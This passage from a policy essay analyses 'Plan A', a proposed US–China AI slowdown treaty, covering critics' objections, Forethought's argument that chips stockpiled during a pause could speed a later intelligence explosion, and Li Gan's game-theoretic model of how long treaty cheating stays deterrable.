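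The inspections would therefore identify issues for governments to dispute but would not decide the outcome. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute-settlement procedures are supposed to produce different results from a simple contest of power. Textile exporters had access to such a procedure when their importers' quotas were due to end.

In a reply below the essay, one of the plan's authors said the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the right choice. The author added that the team would gladly adopt a better institution if somebody designed one, but argued that even without one, a world in which governments can see each other's research and "muddle through" is a significant improvement on the present.

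The critic answered that leaders would weigh the deal's own dangers as well as comparing it with the status quo. They would be exchanging an uncertain risk from AI for a rival's definite power to cripple their economy, and the rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI breakthrough was dangerous enough to justify destroying data centres.

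Both seem right on their own point. Without inspections in the 2031 example, the United States would have learned of the Chinese research much later, so the inspections are useful even if the bargaining goes badly. But a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how it could keep its data centres if it lost an argument. No institution in Plan A has the kind of authority that the European Commission had over national carbon limits.

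A default rule might fill part of the gap. As the plan stands, the Chinese company can presumably carry on if the two presidents don't agree. The treaty could instead forbid any new training method until both countries had approved it, much as MIRI's draft requires both countries' inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs. Each government might withhold approval to win concessions on something else, which would harm useful research. But the rule would treat both countries alike, and neither would have to accept a neutral judge.

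Most disagreements would be less dramatic than the one in 2031. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly cleverer afterwards, though the usual tests don't show it. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that governments could do more than halve the speed of progress in this way.

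The authors had hoped that publication itself would help slow algorithmic progress, since a company gains less from a discovery its competitors can copy. But publication also attracts researchers, who often want credit for their ideas. According to another participant in the discussion, the plan's co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithms must come from regulation. If so, the missing procedure matters even more, because regulators would have to agree on hundreds of small limits as well as a few large ones.

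China may also decline to sign. The LessWrong essay puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and expresses doubt that China would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The author replied that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal, which is plausible but also means that the leading country will have less reason to want one.

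### More chips behind a paused frontier

Forethought's main objection is that Plan A could become dangerous if the governments complied for years and then fell out. The plan holds software back while chips accumulate. If the deal collapsed, a country could use all of those chips to run AI researchers that improve AI. This could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems building better ones. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city to help its people study a fire at the gates.

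The calculation starts from the plan's own figures, in which computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. That growth multiplies computing power by about 125, which Forethought rounds to 100. One more year at the same rate, followed by six at about 1.6 times a year, multiplies it by about a further 80, also rounded to 100. By 2040, the world therefore has about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

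The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast (5²), and a 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it roughly 600 times as fast (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the pause collapsed in 2033 and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

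These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. The plan gives a range for growth after 2034, and the speed-up by 2040 is about 240 at one end of it and 1,600 at the other. If ten times the computing power made research only about three times as fast, as in Gan's model, the speed-up would be 100. The explosion would then take a little under four days, which would still hardly be enough time for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

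Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because companies would publish some that governments then judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. As Forethought points out, if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the plan could do great harm by removing the shortage. During the pause, researchers should also learn how to make AI safer, so an explosion after a collapse in 2039 might be less dangerous than its speed suggests. The effect of that knowledge is harder to estimate than the growth in chips.

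### Limiting hardware first

Forethought leans towards reversing the order. Governments would first ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. They could allow more chips later if that proved wrong. If they built more chips first and then found that they couldn't reliably inspect or destroy them, they would have to demolish extremely valuable property, and its owners would resist.

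*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, agrees that extra chips could leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown, but defends building them. A secret project can copy an algorithm far more easily than it can acquire a large data centre, so progress through software would help cheats more than progress through extra chips. Extra chips would also let governments ban efficient but dangerous designs without giving up useful AI. The post treats the threat to destroy data centres as essential, which makes Forethought's doubts about that threat more serious.

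The post also reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If the risk were equal every year, the chance of this happening in the first five years, before the pause at expert level began, would be 29 per cent. On the team's own numbers, then, the outcome Forethought describes is likely.

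The co-author puts the chance of "a great future" at 95 per cent under a well-executed Plan A, 50 per cent under a simpler slowdown with strict compute caps, and 20 per cent without a slowdown. But the 95 per cent figure assumes that governments follow the scenario. A fair comparison with the simpler plan would also count the cases where they start to follow it and then depart from it.

In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter went further than Forethought and proposed dismantling the chip industry, including the machines needed to rebuild it. The commenter thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to return to the frontier if the deal collapsed. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much larger advantage if nobody else had many.

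Neither side is very sure of its preferred order. Forethought says it doesn't know whether scaling hardware or software is safer overall, but its argument for limiting hardware first seems strong, because governments would learn a lot in the first few years and could add chips more easily than remove them.

### Gan's model of the response window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long a country would have to act if its rival secretly broke a pause. Gan calls this period the response window. In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their models for three years.

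The first step is to calculate how quickly the follower could catch up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it supplies most of the follower's progress at first but less as the gap shrinks. As a result, the follower needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, even though it starts only six months behind.

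Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that waited until month 24 to cheat could therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start. The visible gap between the two countries' models would be unchanged, but the follower could close it in less than half the time.

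| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

Next, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but 1.0 if it is, because the other country restarts its own programme. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. If the chance is any higher, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement.

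The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breach. A 12-month window requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, and a six-month window requires twice that. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for a detection rate of about 0.056 a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

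The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Afterwards, they could still deter it, but doing so would cost them more than they gained from the agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
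| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the example's three-year length. After 31.8 months, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

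### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumed most of the important inputs, including the growth in computing power, the price of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for how much countries value survival and control. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. The reason for the decline is more general. A paused rival becomes easier to overtake as chips accumulate, unless something offsets their growth.

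The model also counts being overtaken as a defeat. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. In that case, a breakout would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

Deterrence at the minimum level of monitoring is also rather weak. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Most governments would want better protection than that against a rival with superintelligence, and would have to spend more on monitoring to get it.

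The threat to restart a race can lose credibility if the race is very dangerous. Gan's game sets the risk of catastrophe from a race at 40 per cent. When Gan raises it to the 80 per cent implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race during the first six months. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because the threat is not credible until safety research has made a race survivable.

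Under Plan A, countries would respond to cheating by destroying the cheater's computers, rather than by restarting their own programmes as they do in Gan. If they could destroy the computers within hours, the growth in chips would matter much less. But if they hesitated, as Forethought expects, they would be left with something like Gan's response.

### What a five-year pause would need

The plan's pause is two years longer than the one in Gan's main example. If computing power kept doubling every six months, Gan's equations imply that by the end of the fifth year the follower could catch up in little more than a month. For cooperation to remain supportable until then, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the leader would have to respond almost immediately.

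Plan A doesn't let computing power grow that fast during the pause, though. It expects growth of between 1.3 and 2 times a year after 2034, compared with 4 times a year in Gan's example. Putting these rates into Gan's equations and leaving the other inputs alone gives roughly the following dates:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Follower starts six months behind | Equal countries, 12-month lead decisive |
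|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan's assumption) | Month 19 | Month 12 |
| 2 times | Month 34 | Month 22 |
| 1.6 times | Month 49 | Month 32 |
| 1.3 times | After the pause ends | Month 60 |

Slower growth in computing power could therefore make the agreement last more than twice as long. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months throughout the pause. This supports Forethought's case for limiting hardware, although a complete stop would also remove the extra chips that the plan would use for safer designs.

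The last column is probably closer to Plan A. By 2035 companies would have been publishing their algorithms for years, and China would have gained much of the computing power it now lacks. The early stages would make the two countries more alike, which may help persuade China to sign but would leave each country less time to respond. At the middle growth rate, cooperation between equals would last a little over half of the five-year pause. Matched safety research would extend cooperation to about month 45. If a six-month lead were enough to win, cooperation could not start without cheaper monitoring.

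An early stage can therefore change conduct a great deal and still weaken the later one. In its first years, Plan A would open laboratories to inspection and stop companies from training in secret, which no government has yet achieved. During the same years, both countries would fill the audited sites with chips and learn how to use them. Even if both governments complied perfectly through 2034, either could break the pause within months.

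Inspectors would need to track the response window as well as compliance. In Gan's example, a system that detects cheating within ten months is fast enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the same system would detect cheating too late. Gan suggests detection standards that tighten over time or an earlier restart. Negotiators could write either into the treaty in 2029, before the chips accumulate.
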